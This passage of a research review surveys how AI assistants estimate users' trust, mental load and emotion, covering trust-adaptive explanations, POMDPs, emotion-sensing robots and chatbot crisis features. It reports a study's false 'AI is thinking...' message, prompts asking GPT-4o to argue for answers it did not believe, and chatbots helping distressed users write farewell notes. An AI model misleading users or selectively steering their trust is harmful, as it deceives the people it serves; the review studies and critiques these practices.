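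### Reliability and validity

All these comparisons concern validity, which is whether a score matches the person's actual state. An estimate also needs reliability, meaning that the same text gets the same score each time. A program that labelled every message "calm" would be perfectly reliable but useless to an assistant. A score that changes every time the program runs on the same text cannot be valid, because the person's state when they wrote it has not changed.

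Language models choose their words partly at random, so their scores can change even when the input does not. Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) measured this variation in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*. They divided 15 calls to a Polish call centre into 552 segments and gave the audio and transcripts to GPT-4o audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model scored the same material four times on 213 metrics, from the number of words to the intensity of emotion.

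The researchers calculated an intraclass correlation for each metric, which compares real differences between segments with random differences between runs:

ICC = (MS_B − MS_W) / (MS_B + (k − 1) × MS_W)

MS_B is the variation between segments, MS_W is the variation between repeated scores of the same segment, and k is the number of runs. With MS_B = 10, MS_W = 2 and k = 4, a single score has a reliability of 8 / 16 = 0.5. The average of all four runs is more reliable because random errors partly cancel. Its reliability is (MS_B − MS_W) / MS_B = 8 / 10 = 0.8.

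Krzemińska and colleagues counted a metric as excellent at 0.9 or above. For single scores, GPT-4o audio reached this on 88 of the 213 metrics, Gemini 2.0 Flash on 46 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 126. Only 31 metrics were excellent in all three models, and the models gave nearly identical values for just 9 of those. At least 17 of the 31 were counts or lengths, such as the number of words, turns or questions, most of which an ordinary program can compute exactly.

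The reliability of a few single scores shows where the trouble lies:

| Metric | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the current turn | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Emotion, negative to positive | 0.880 | 0.914 | 0.926 |
| Emotional intensity of the wording | 0.765 | 0.728 | 0.774 |
| Shift in negative–positive emotion | 0.052 | −0.032 | 0.254 |

The models' ratings of how positive a segment was were fairly consistent, but their scores for the shift in emotion were close to noise. This is a problem for an adaptive assistant, which has to detect whether the user has become more frustrated since its last reply. One likely reason for the noise is that a shift is the difference between two estimates, so the errors in both add up, while the real change from one moment to the next is often small.

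Low reliability also limits validity. In classical test theory, a score cannot correlate with anything else more strongly than the square root of its reliability. The shift score from GPT-4o audio had a reliability of 0.254, so it could correlate with customers' own reports at no more than about 0.50, even if randomness between runs were its only flaw.

Averaging four runs raised the number of metrics that were excellent in all three models from 31 to 89. Krzemińska and colleagues accept such averages for studying conversations afterwards but not for adapting to the user during them, partly because, they argue, an average no longer describes the user's state at a given moment. That objection seems too strong, since all four runs score the same segment. The practical obstacle is the expense of running the model four times on every message.

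The study did not test whether the scores were valid, on the grounds that people are not a stable reference for such judgements. But without some comparison with people, a consistent score may not measure the user's state at all. Turning down the model's randomness setting would make the scores more repeatable but no closer to what the caller felt. In the social media study, the five models agreed unanimously about whether an emotion was present in 84 percent of posts on average, compared with 70 percent for the human readers, yet the models often disagreed with the person who wrote the post.

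All three models are now old, and newer ones may be steadier. Gemini 2.5 was more reliable than Gemini 2.0 on most kinds of metric, but average reliability on emotional metrics fell from 0.50 to 0.45. A developer who switches to a newer model would therefore have to test the estimates again.

### Signs of mental load

Researchers usually measure mental load with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that asks people to rate a task on six scales, including mental demand and effort. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), participants rated their effort at 2.98 on average after a complex dialogue with a chatbot and 2.00 after a simple one. They also took longer to respond. This suggests that a conversation with an assistant can itself add to mental load. The difference in effort was about three-quarters of a standard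 deviation, which is clear in a group average but leaves many individuals hard to tell apart. Response time is also ambiguous outside an experiment, because a user who takes four minutes to reply may be struggling or may be doing something else.

People usually fill in the NASA-TLX after finishing a task, which is too late for an assistant to use the scores to shorten its next answer. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) searched the conversations themselves for two signs of difficulty: repeating or rewording an earlier request, and asking for clarification after a misunderstanding. Their data was more than 84,000 ChatGPT and Gemini conversations about money and health, which American users had agreed to share for payment.

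Whether longer answers were harder for users depended on how varied the vocabulary was. In short answers, a more varied vocabulary went with fewer repeated requests, but this advantage shrank as answers grew longer. People who were comparing options or trying to learn something also had more trouble than those looking up a fact. An assistant therefore cannot estimate mental load from the length of its answers alone.

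Wang and colleagues stress that these behaviours do not measure mental load directly. They appear only when difficulty disrupts the conversation, and people also reword a request when the answer was simply poor. The method would miss the exhausted shopkeeper, because she asks nothing further, so her conversation looks successful.

### Counting words

Another approach looks for signs of a state in the user's choice of words. The best-known tool is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, or LIWC, which James Pennebaker and other psychologists began developing in the 1990s. It has a dictionary that sorts words into categories, such as negative emotion, certainty or tentativeness, and it reports what percentage of a text falls into each. Researchers then compare the percentage with what is normal for similar texts, using a z-score:

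z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the percentage in this text, μ is the average for comparable texts and σ is their standard deviation. Suppose tentative words such as "maybe" normally make up 2.5 percent of a message, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If a 40-word message contains two such words, they make up 5 percent and the z-score is 1.25, or slightly more tentative than usual. But "Maybe raise them by 20?" has only five words, so a single "maybe" makes up 20 percent and the z-score is 8.75. One word can therefore produce an extreme score in a short message, and short messages are common in chat.

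Word counts are reliable, in that the same text always gives the same result, but they may not accurately measure what the writer feels. A simple count treats "I'm not worried" as a sign of worry. Mental load is harder to estimate because few people write about how much attention they have left. A program has to infer it from indirect signs, such as simpler sentences or more hesitant wording, which can equally come from haste, writing in a second language or typing on a phone.

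A co-founder of the company that holds the exclusive commercial rights to LIWC has proposed adding such scores to a language model's context, the text it reads before it replies. The software would score each message on measures such as uncertainty and overload, and the model would adjust its reply without retraining or instructions about style. The test used five simulated customers of a support service, including one who was anxious, overloaded and worried about a missing package. Five language models compared replies written with and without the scores, and chose those with the scores every time. Average ratings were also higher with the scores, at 9.36 instead of 8.08 for clarity and 9.28 instead of 7.32 for reassurance, on a scale from 0 to 10.

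The test shows that a model changes its replies when it receives such scores, and that other models rate the new replies favorably. It cannot show that the scores were right, because simulated customers have no mental load or anxiety to compare them with. It also doesn't show that real customers would prefer the new replies. In *AttuneBench*, the rankings of replies by 5 of the 11 models tended slightly toward the reverse of the participants' own, so favorable ratings from language models are weak evidence of what people want. The proposer, who disclosed the commercial interest, called the findings preliminary and asked for larger evaluations with people.

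It is also unclear whether the scores made the difference, since any hint that the customer's state matters might lead a model to write something more reassuring. A better test would have real customers report their own load and rate the replies. Some replies would be based on the customer's actual scores, some on another customer's scores, and some only on an instruction to consider how the customer feels. If all three kinds did equally well, the word counts would not be improving the replies.

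## Adapting advice to the user's trust

If an assistant knew how much its user trusted it, it could present the same advice differently to a doubtful user and an uncritical one. Srinivasan and Thomason call such a change a trust-adaptive intervention. Their trust estimators were too weak to trigger one reliably, so the assistant in their experiments used participants' own trust ratings, from 0 to 10. Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments*, propose inferring trust from brain, heart and eye sensors, but they describe only a design. Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments show what an assistant might achieve if it could read trust directly.

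### How trust affects the use of advice

Laypeople answered school science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for invented patients. Without help, the laypeople got 67 percent right and the doctors 74 percent. A simulated assistant advised them. For each problem, it drew a confidence level between 50 and 95 percent and gave the correct answer with that probability, so its confidence was well calibrated. Some laypeople had an overconfident version.

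Srinivasan and Thomason analysed only the problems on which a participant's first answer differed from the assistant's, since people who already agree with advice almost never change their minds. Doctors accepted 26 percent of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 percent otherwise, so low trust was not the only reason they rejected correct advice.

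An intervention could lower over-reliance simply by making people more stubborn, at the price of more under-reliance. To detect this, Srinivasan and Thomason add the two rates together. Let a_R be the share of right advice that people accept and a_W the share of wrong advice that they accept. Under-reliance is then 1 − a_R and over-reliance is a_W, so:

total = (1 − a_R) + a_W = 1 − (a_R − a_W)

If people accept 60 percent of right advice and 40 percent of wrong advice, their rates of rejecting right advice and accepting wrong advice add up to 0.8. If they grow more stubborn and accept 50 and 30 percent, the total is still 0.8. It falls only when people get better at telling right advice from wrong, which is close to what Lee and See mean by resolution.

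### Arguments for and against the advice

In the first experiment, the assistant added a supporting explanation whenever a participant's trust was 4 or below. GPT-4o had written a three- or four-sentence explanation in favour of each possible answer, and participants had to wait 15 seconds before making their final choice. One comparison group saw explanations on every problem, and another saw none.

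When users' trust was low, the adaptive version reduced under-reliance by 13 to 31 percent compared with no explanations, depending on the task. It reduced total inappropriate reliance by 9 to 38 percent and improved final accuracy by 10 to 19 percent. The gains were largest with the overconfident assistant.

Explaining every time worked less well. It lowered the doctors' accuracy and made distrustful laypeople reject correct advice from the calibrated assistant more often. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always see explanations meet many misleading ones and stop believing them. This is plausible because their prompt told GPT-4o to argue convincingly even for an answer it did not believe, so wrong advice also came with an argument for it. It is unclear how much the text itself helped, because every explanation came with a 15-second wait and no distrustful group had the wait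 alone.

In the second experiment, the assistant gave reasons against its own advice when the user's trust was 9 or 10. In one example, it diagnosed a child with acute laryngitis, then pointed out that the pain was in the right tonsil and under the jaw, which might suggest tonsillitis. At moments of high trust, these counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23 percent and the total by 19 to 36 percent, and improved accuracy by 8 to 20 percent. Showing them every time again helped less, and with the overconfident assistant it left trusting users worse off than showing none.

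A third experiment used both kinds of explanation with the calibrated assistant. This combination had the highest accuracy and the lowest total on both tasks, and neither kind interfered with the other.

The content of an explanation matters as well as its timing. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people and AI answering questions together and found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12 percent. Users can check that evidence, whereas GPT-4o's explanations only had to be persuasive.

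### Pauses, real and false

The fourth experiment used the science questions and the calibrated assistant, and changed only the timing. When trust was high, participants had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the advice before they could answer. This pause improved accuracy and reduced the total, although it added no information. When trust was low, participants saw the message "AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the advice appeared. Srinivasan and Thomason expected the message to make people take the advice more seriously, but it did not help.

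The message was also untrue, because the simulated assistant did no extra reasoning. If the message had worked, it would have raised people's trust in the advice without improving the advice. A user who found out would have good reason to doubt the assistant's later messages, including true ones about its confidence. The forced pause did help, and it required no deception. An assistant that does reason longer about a hard question can truthfully tell the user so, but the experiment didn't test a true message, so its effect is unknown.

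### The test with a language model

In the fifth experiment, a real model gave the advice on science questions: LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from 2024. For each question, it generated ten chains of reasoning, each ending in an answer. The most common answer became the advice, and its share of the ten became the stated confidence. When trust was low, participants also saw one of the chains that led to the advice. When it was high, they saw a chain that had reached the other answer, if there was one. Thirty people used this version and thirty used one that never adapted.

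| User's trust | Measure | No adaptation | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low or high | Final accuracy | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Low or high | Total of over- and under-reliance | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Low | Under-reliance | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| High | Over-reliance | 56.4% | 42.4% |

The accuracy figures look low because they cover disagreements at extreme trust, where the user favors one of two options and the model favors the other, so choosing at random would give 50 percent. By the formula above, the fall in the total means that people accepted right advice 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong advice without adaptation, and 31.8 points more often with it.

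These results come from small groups of 30 laypeople or 20 doctors each, many of whom seldom reported very low or very high trust. Srinivasan and Thomason also averaged the results of the first two experiments by person, including only people who had at least three relevant problems. The trends were similar, but in this analysis most comparisons at extreme trust had fewer than ten people, and comparisons for the total had fewer than five.

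Comparing only moments of low trust can also mislead. Participants were randomly assigned to groups, but the adaptation could change who later reported low trust. If explanations raise trust among the users who are easiest to persuade, the low-trust comparison loses those users and keeps those who are harder to persuade. Comparing all moments avoids this bias, and the adaptive versions still did better in almost every case, but by less. Srinivasan and Thomason did not test whether these differences were statistically significant.

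The setting was unusually favourable too, since participants learned the correct answer after every problem. Asking them to rate their trust repeatedly seems to have had little effect on accuracy. In a separate check, participants who gave ratings were 61.9 percent accurate, compared with 60.2 percent for those who did not.

### Selective transparency

In the combined version, the assistant shows distrustful users reasons to accept its advice and trusting users reasons to doubt it. One objection is that the assistant selects which of its reasons to reveal in order to steer each user's response. Srinivasan and Thomason answer that full transparency also has drawbacks, since earlier studies found that explanations can increase over-reliance. They compare their method with other forms of selective transparency, in which a system reveals its reasoning in stages or on request. They accept that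 their method will not suit every setting, and they encourage developers to tell users that the assistant is modelling their trust.

Their results support part of this answer, because constant explanations did worse than well-timed ones. But the people who always saw explanations saw only one kind, either for the advice or against it. No group always saw both, which is the obvious transparent alternative. The experiments also didn't test whether the effect persists when users know why an explanation has appeared. A doctor might discount a counter-explanation if she knew the assistant had shown it because it had classified her as too trusting.

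Srinivasan and Thomason also reject any use of trust modelling that misrepresents what the AI believes. They came close to this themselves when they prompted GPT-4o for convincing arguments regardless of its beliefs. Their LLaMA test was more honest because the arguments came from the model's own attempts at the question, and a counter-explanation appeared only when at least one attempt had reached the other answer. Even so, an assistant rewarded for raising trust would have an incentive to show only supporting explanations.

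### When high trust is deserved

A trust rating of 9 or 10 triggered a counter-explanation regardless of how reliable the assistant was. But trust is miscalibrated only if it differs from the assistant's reliability. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) makes the same criticism of research that measures trust with a single overall rating.

The size of the problem depends on how much better the assistant is than the user. Suppose a layperson answers 67 of 100 questions correctly and the assistant answers 71, roughly as in the experiments, and their errors are unrelated. The assistant will be right and she will be wrong on about 23 questions (0.71 × 33), and the reverse will be true on about 19 (0.29 × 67). Suppose also that she would normally accept all the advice, but counter-explanations make her reject a fifth of the wrong advice and a tenth of the right advice. She then gains about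 four correct answers and loses about two.

If the assistant instead gets 95 of 100 right, it is right where she is wrong on about 31 questions, and wrong where she is right on about 3. With the same counter-explanations, she now gains less than one correct answer and loses about three. The total of over- and under-reliance would still improve by 10 percentage points, as in the first case, because it weights the two rates equally however many questions each covers. Current assistants rarely miss school science questions, so the second case is more realistic for these questions.

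Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be less of a problem when the assistant is much more accurate than the user, and they suggest comparing the user's trust with the assistant's trustworthiness. They add that over-reliance and under-reliance may not be equally serious. A company that sells an assistant to doctors may worry more about over-reliance, because it could be liable for the harm.

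Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that makes this comparison. It estimates the user's trust from whether she accepts its answers and how she rates them, then subtracts an estimate of its own trustworthiness, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. In one session on a legal task, the researchers planted a flaw in an answer, which lowered the trustworthiness estimate to 0.492 while the trust estimate was 0.876. The gap of 0.384 was above the threshold of 0.06, so the chatbot classed it as over-trust. After the user rated the answer, the trust estimate fell to 0.650.

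The trustworthiness estimate is the weak point. In the study, it changed only when a hidden observer entered a judgement, before the model had received the prompt, so it did not measure the quality of the answer. The estimate started at 0.925, the underlying model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Every session therefore began with apparent under-trust, and the chatbot responded by telling users they could rely on it. A good exam score is weak evidence of how well a model handles a particular contract, so such a message could create the over-trust it is supposed to prevent.

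Ding and colleagues did not design their study of 15 participants and 144 recorded steps to show cause and effect, but it suggests that a standard warning to check the output does little to reduce over-trust. When the warning was the only response to over-trust, the trust estimate stayed the same on 21 of 26 steps. Explanations that added background to an answer raised trust on three of the four over-trust steps where they appeared, when it needed to fall. Counter-explanations instead argue against the answer.

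Lowering a user's trust in an AI may not be enough to change how much they rely on it. According to *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), people can change what they say they believe about an AI and still rely on it as before. Experiments therefore need to measure what users do with the advice as well as how they rate the assistant.

### Making everyone stop and think

A system can also slow every user down without estimating anyone's trust. Cognitive forcing means adding steps that interrupt a quick judgement, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it on AI advice with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that identified it correctly 75 percent of the time. In the ordinary versions, the AI's suggestion and explanation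 appeared at once. In the forcing versions, people had to click to see them, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64 percent of the time in the ordinary versions and 48 percent in the forcing versions. They found the right ingredient 8 percent of the time in the ordinary versions and 27 percent in the forcing versions. People who worked on the same meals without AI found it 49 percent of the time, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. Over all meals, including those where the AI was right, accuracy was nearly the same, at 56 percent in the ordinary versions and 57 percent in the forcing versions.

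Participants also found the forcing versions more complex. On the full task, which included choosing a replacement, these versions mainly helped people with a high need for cognition, a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. The version with the 30-second wait displayed a false message that the AI was processing the image, and the later "AI is thinking..." message was also false.

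*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, warns that too much friction can increase mental load, worsen performance or reduce trust. Pausing only when a user's trust is high would spare other users this friction. However, Srinivasan and Thomason had no group that paused on every problem, so they could not compare selective pauses with constant ones.

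### Learning which help to give

Srinivasan and Thomason set their thresholds by hand after seeing how reliance varied with trust. A program can instead learn from data which kind of help leads to good decisions. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had people choose the better of two exercise plans for invented clients. The program could offer no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a recommendation and explanation only on request. It distinguished 64 situations by the person's need for cognition, two measures of their knowledge, the topic, and whether the AI's recommendation was right.

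For each situation s and kind of help a, the program keeps a value Q(s, a). When the aim is accurate decisions, the update after each answer is:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r − Q(s, a))

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets how far one answer moves Q. If Q is 0.60 and α is 0.1, a correct answer raises Q to 0.64 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.54. As answers accumulate, Q approaches the share of correct decisions, and the program then chooses the help with the highest Q. The training data came from 142 people who each made 24 such decisions, an average of about 13 for each of the 256 combinations of situation and help.

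In two later experiments, with 316 and 964 people, participants made more accurate decisions with this program than when they always saw a recommendation and an explanation. In the larger experiment, people with a low need for cognition got 77 percent right, compared with 73 percent for the AI alone. A program trained to improve learning helped people learn more than the accuracy program did only if they had a low need for cognition, and only in the first experiment.

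The gain in accuracy is less impressive because the program had information about whether the AI was right. Much of the gain came from withholding wrong recommendations, which a system with that information could simply correct. Buçinca and colleagues call this setup an unrealistic simplification but used it to make the results easier to interpret. A real program would have only an uncertain estimate of whether the AI was right.

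In their data, people with a high need for cognition clicked to see optional help 52 percent of the time, and those with a low need only 21 percent. If selective transparency relied on users clicking a button to see the assistant's reasons, many would therefore not see them.

*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces Modiste, a tool that needs no advance data about a user and learns as she works. For each new question, one version finds the most similar questions she has already answered and compares how often she was wrong with each kind of support. If she got three of five wrong alone and one of five wrong with a model's answer, it will usually show the model's answer. It sometimes tries a less familiar kind of support to learn more about it. Computer scientists call this kind of method a contextual bandit.

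Eighty people tested Modiste on one of two tasks. Thirty identified animals in pictures that Bhatt and colleagues had corrupted so that the best support depended on the animal. On this task, the version of Modiste based on similar questions led to fewer errors than any fixed rule, including one learned from other people. The other fifty answered MMLU exam questions with or without a language model's answer. Modiste did better than never showing the model's answer but no better than always showing it, because it helped most people. Personal adaptation is thus most useful when the help needed varies between users or questions.

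Srinivasan and Thomason object that this method assumes people will keep responding to a kind of support in the same way, even though each experience changes their trust. A user who made few errors with the model's answers while she was checking them may make more once she stops checking. A bandit could also account for her current trust, but it would then need more answers from each person, and Modiste had only 60 to 100.

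### Decisions without a correct answer

All these methods learn from, or are judged by, answers that can be marked right or wrong. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that many real decisions are different. In their example, a hiker in fog asks an AI which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The AI correctly recommends the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. She is right to believe the recommendation, but it does not help her decide whether to take either path, turn back or wait for the fog to clear.

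Benk and Sokol distinguish between choosing an option, choosing how to decide, and working out what the goals and options are. Trust calibration helps with the narrow question of whether to accept a recommendation, and they accept that this is useful when a problem is well defined. They want AI to help with the wider questions too, but concede that such help is hard to evaluate because people tend to judge a decision by how it turned out.

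The shopkeeper's question is well defined as long as she only wants her old prices back. To help her decide whether those prices were still right after the sale, the assistant would have to ask about her costs, her competitors and what she wanted the sale to achieve, however much she trusted its arithmetic. Adapting the answer to her trust would not help her make that decision.

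## Adapting to mental load, emotion and distress

Srinivasan and Thomason could ask participants to rate their trust after every problem, but asking the exhausted shopkeeper to rate her mental load would give her one more thing to read. An assistant that adapts to mental load therefore has to infer it from signs such as a reworded request, and choose its next answer without knowing whether it has inferred correctly.

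### Acting on a hidden state

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical description of this kind of choice. It has a hidden state (here, whether the user is overloaded), actions (a long answer or a short one) and observations (whether she rewords her question). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Because the program cannot see the state, it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every action and observation:

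b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Here b(s) is the old belief, T is the probability that action a moves the user from state s to state s′, and O is the probability of observing o once she is in s′. The sign ∝ means the program then scales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 0.30 that the shopkeeper is overloaded, and sends her four paragraphs. An overloaded reader stays overloaded with probability 0.9, and a long answer overloads a rested reader with probability 0.2. The probability of overload has therefore risen before she replies:

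0.9 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.41

She then asks the same question in different words. Suppose 60 percent of overloaded users do this after a long answer, and 20 percent of others:

(0.6 × 0.41) / (0.6 × 0.41 + 0.2 × 0.59) = 0.246 / 0.364 = 0.68

If she had moved on to a new question instead, the same calculation would have given 0.26.

To choose an action, the program also needs a reward for each outcome. For example, a long answer might be worth 10 to a rested user and −20 to an overloaded one, while a short answer might be worth 10 to an overloaded user and −5 to a rested one who wanted the detail. At a belief of 0.68 that the user is overloaded, the expected reward is −10.4 for a long answer and 5.2 for a short one, so the program chooses the short one. At 0.26, the expected rewards are 2.2 and −1.1, so it chooses the long one. The choice switches at a belief of one third. Horvitz's threshold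 gives the same value, because shortening the answer gains 30 points for an overloaded user and loses 15 for a rested one, and 15 / (30 + 15) = 1/3.

Unlike Horvitz's threshold, a POMDP also accounts for later turns. A long answer may leave the user too tired for the next one. A quick "Shall I go on?" may earn little immediate reward but make the assistant's belief about the user's state more accurate. Solving a POMDP means finding the rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward over the whole interaction, usually with later rewards weighted slightly less.

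### Managing memory load

*Balancing the Mental Load*, a 2026 study by van Sinttruije, Oliehoek and Oertel at Delft University of Technology, tested this method on 120 online participants, who played a game based on defusing a bomb. In each of twelve trials, an AI agent gave the participant a sequence of wires to remember, the participant cut the right ones to solve a puzzle, and the game then tested their memory of the sequence. For the last six trials, the researchers added a red timer and a $3 bonus that depended on both the participant and a supposed partner working faster without losing accuracy.

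The hidden state was the number of wires the participant could remember at that moment, from 3 to 10. The agent chose how many wires to give, also from 3 to 10, and then observed whether the participant recalled them correctly. It earned 100 points for matching the participant's capacity, but lost 10 for giving too few wires and 50 for giving too many, which made it cautious about overload.

Forty people played with a POMDP whose probabilities came from psychological theory, and another forty played with a simple rule that added a wire after each correct answer and removed one after two failures in a row. The researchers fitted a second POMDP to data from these two groups and gave it to a third group of forty. Both POMDP groups gave more correct answers overall than the group with the simple rule. The average number of wires did not differ significantly, so easier tasks do not explain the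 result.

The regression that van Sinttruije and colleagues fitted implies roughly these chances of a correct answer:

| Agent | First trial | Last trial |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 75% | 34% |
| POMDP from theory | 41% | 83% |
| POMDP fitted to data | 57% | 70% |

The POMDP groups started worse but finished better. Part of this pattern probably comes from the simple rule, which starts with an easy three wires and keeps adding more. It adds a wire after one success but removes one only after two failures in a row, so a person whose memory stays the same will eventually fail more often than she succeeds. A rule that aimed for a moderate success rate would have been a harder test for the POMDP.

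The researchers also built some advance knowledge of the experiment into the theory-based POMDP. They programmed it to predict that memory would improve in the first five trials, drop at the sixth because of stress, and decline from the ninth because of fatigue. An assistant helping a shopkeeper has no advance schedule of when the shopkeeper will be stressed or tired.

Participants rated 59 percent of trials with this version "difficult", compared with 66 percent under the simple rule, and their stress seemed to rise less under pressure. The fitted version brought no further benefit. Van Sinttruije and colleagues suggest that it may have been fitted too closely to the earlier participants' data. Those data also came from other people, so they gave the agent little information about its current user.

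They propose that conversational agents could adjust the amount and complexity of information in the same way. But their agent received a right or wrong answer after every trial, and they assumed this signal was misleading only 10 percent of the time. A chat assistant has to rely on more ambiguous signs, like reworded requests.

### Responding to emotion

Emotion is even harder to test, because an assistant that responds to emotion usually changes several things at once. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026) compared two versions of a small talking robot, Misty II, that helped people solve a mystery. Participants first had to identify a suspect among 24 by asking Misty yes-or-no questions. Then they searched technical logs to locate a missing robot, with Misty's help if they wanted it.

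The robot transcribed each person's speech, and a small language model labelled the emotion in their words, such as joy, frustration or anxiety. The responsive version used these labels to decide when to encourage people, acknowledge their frustration or suggest reasoning together. It also offered guidance when they seemed stuck. The neutral version answered questions and checked in briefly after long silences.

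Heron and Lau left five of the 29 participants out of the main analysis because speech recognition had failed in more than 60 percent of those participants' exchanges. On one questionnaire, average trust among the other 24 was 67 out of 100 with the responsive robot and 39 with the neutral one. On another, the averages were 77 and 59. Accuracy on the tasks was 66 percent with the responsive robot and 60 percent with the neutral one, which was not a reliable difference. On the task that required the robot's help, 9 of 14 people found the suspect with the responsive version and 3 of 10 with the neutral one, but that difference could also be due to chance.

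The effect on trust is less certain than these averages suggest. Adjusting for attitudes to robots and for being a native English speaker reduced the gains to about 15 and 13 points. When Heron and Lau added the five failed sessions back, both estimates fell to about 7 points, and the plausible range for each included zero. Excluding those sessions may have inflated the effect, because the robot's manner could affect whether a conversation broke down.

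It is also doubtful that reading emotion produced the gain. The classifier detected frustration about once per session with the responsive robot, yet the robot encouraged people in 36 percent of its turns, so much of its encouragement did not depend on detecting frustration. It also gave helpful guidance in 84 percent of turns, compared with 68 percent for the neutral robot, and made fewer unhelpful contributions. People may have trusted it more because it helped them more. To isolate the value of the emotion estimates, researchers would need a third robot that was as helpful and encouraging as the responsive one but did not use the estimates.

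In a text conversation, a model can try to infer why a user is upset before it replies. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EmoLLM*, trained a small chat model to infer the facts of the situation, the user's needs, how the user probably judges the situation in light of those needs, and the resulting emotion. The model then chooses a strategy and replies. With these steps, a model could give the shopkeeper with the lost delivery the supplier's phone number, whereas with only an emotion label it might offer sympathy.

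During training, the model also predicted how each reply would change the user's needs and emotions, and another model scored whether the prediction was plausible. Zhang and colleagues limited these predictions to a few steps because errors accumulate. Emotional outcomes were better with their model than with the one they started from, but the users were simulated, so the model may have learned what comforts simulated users rather than real people. *AttuneBench* found that emotion estimates for real people still have low accuracy.

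### What assistants do about distress

A user in danger may need help from a person as well as an adjusted reply. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) notes that this is about 1.35 million people a week if ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users.

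The post includes a sample reply to a frightened user who is convinced that aircraft are stealing her thoughts. The reply acknowledges her fear and says plainly that no aircraft can do this. It then slows the conversation down by asking her to name five things she can see and to breathe out for longer than she breathes in. It suggests talking to a professional, a friend or the American crisis line 988, and asks what frightens her most. ChatGPT also moves sensitive conversations to safer models and suggests breaks during long sessions.

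Clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired ones from the updated GPT-5 than from the earlier GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed on 71 to 77 percent of judgements, so even experts often differ on what a good reply is.

A request can also look harmless until you know what the user said earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In the company's tests on deliberately difficult cases, the rate of safe responses improved by 50 percent in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39 percent when the signs were spread over several conversations. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without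 the summaries. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra further improves how ChatGPT handles danger that is apparent only from context.

Anthropic scans conversations with its assistant Claude using a classifier, a small AI model separate from Claude. When the classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts, the user sees a banner pointing to trained listeners and local helplines, regardless of what Claude writes. The banner can also offer a digital safety plan, which Anthropic describes as a short personal plan for getting through such moments.

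A stronger step is to alert someone the user trusts. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults name a friend, relative or caregiver in advance. Thurrott's *ChatGPT Expands Safety Options With New Trusted Contact Feature for Adults* reports that ChatGPT first warns the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation instead. Trained staff then review the case and decide whether to send a notification, which gives only the general reason and includes none of the chat.

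### Spotting a crisis and acting on it

Outside tests show that AI models respond better to distressed users than they used to, but some clear gaps remain. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. Recent models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions, but most were still too willing to help with tasks such as farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) covers another set of tests, in which models handled explicit suicide risk better than less obvious cases, such as an eating disorder that the user presented as dieting or fitness.

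In October 2026, *TIME* reported that, according to new research, chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources (*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*). The finding matches a study that the company Scale AI published that month. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, for which clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages. The user sent one message in 299 of the conversations and three in nearly all the others.

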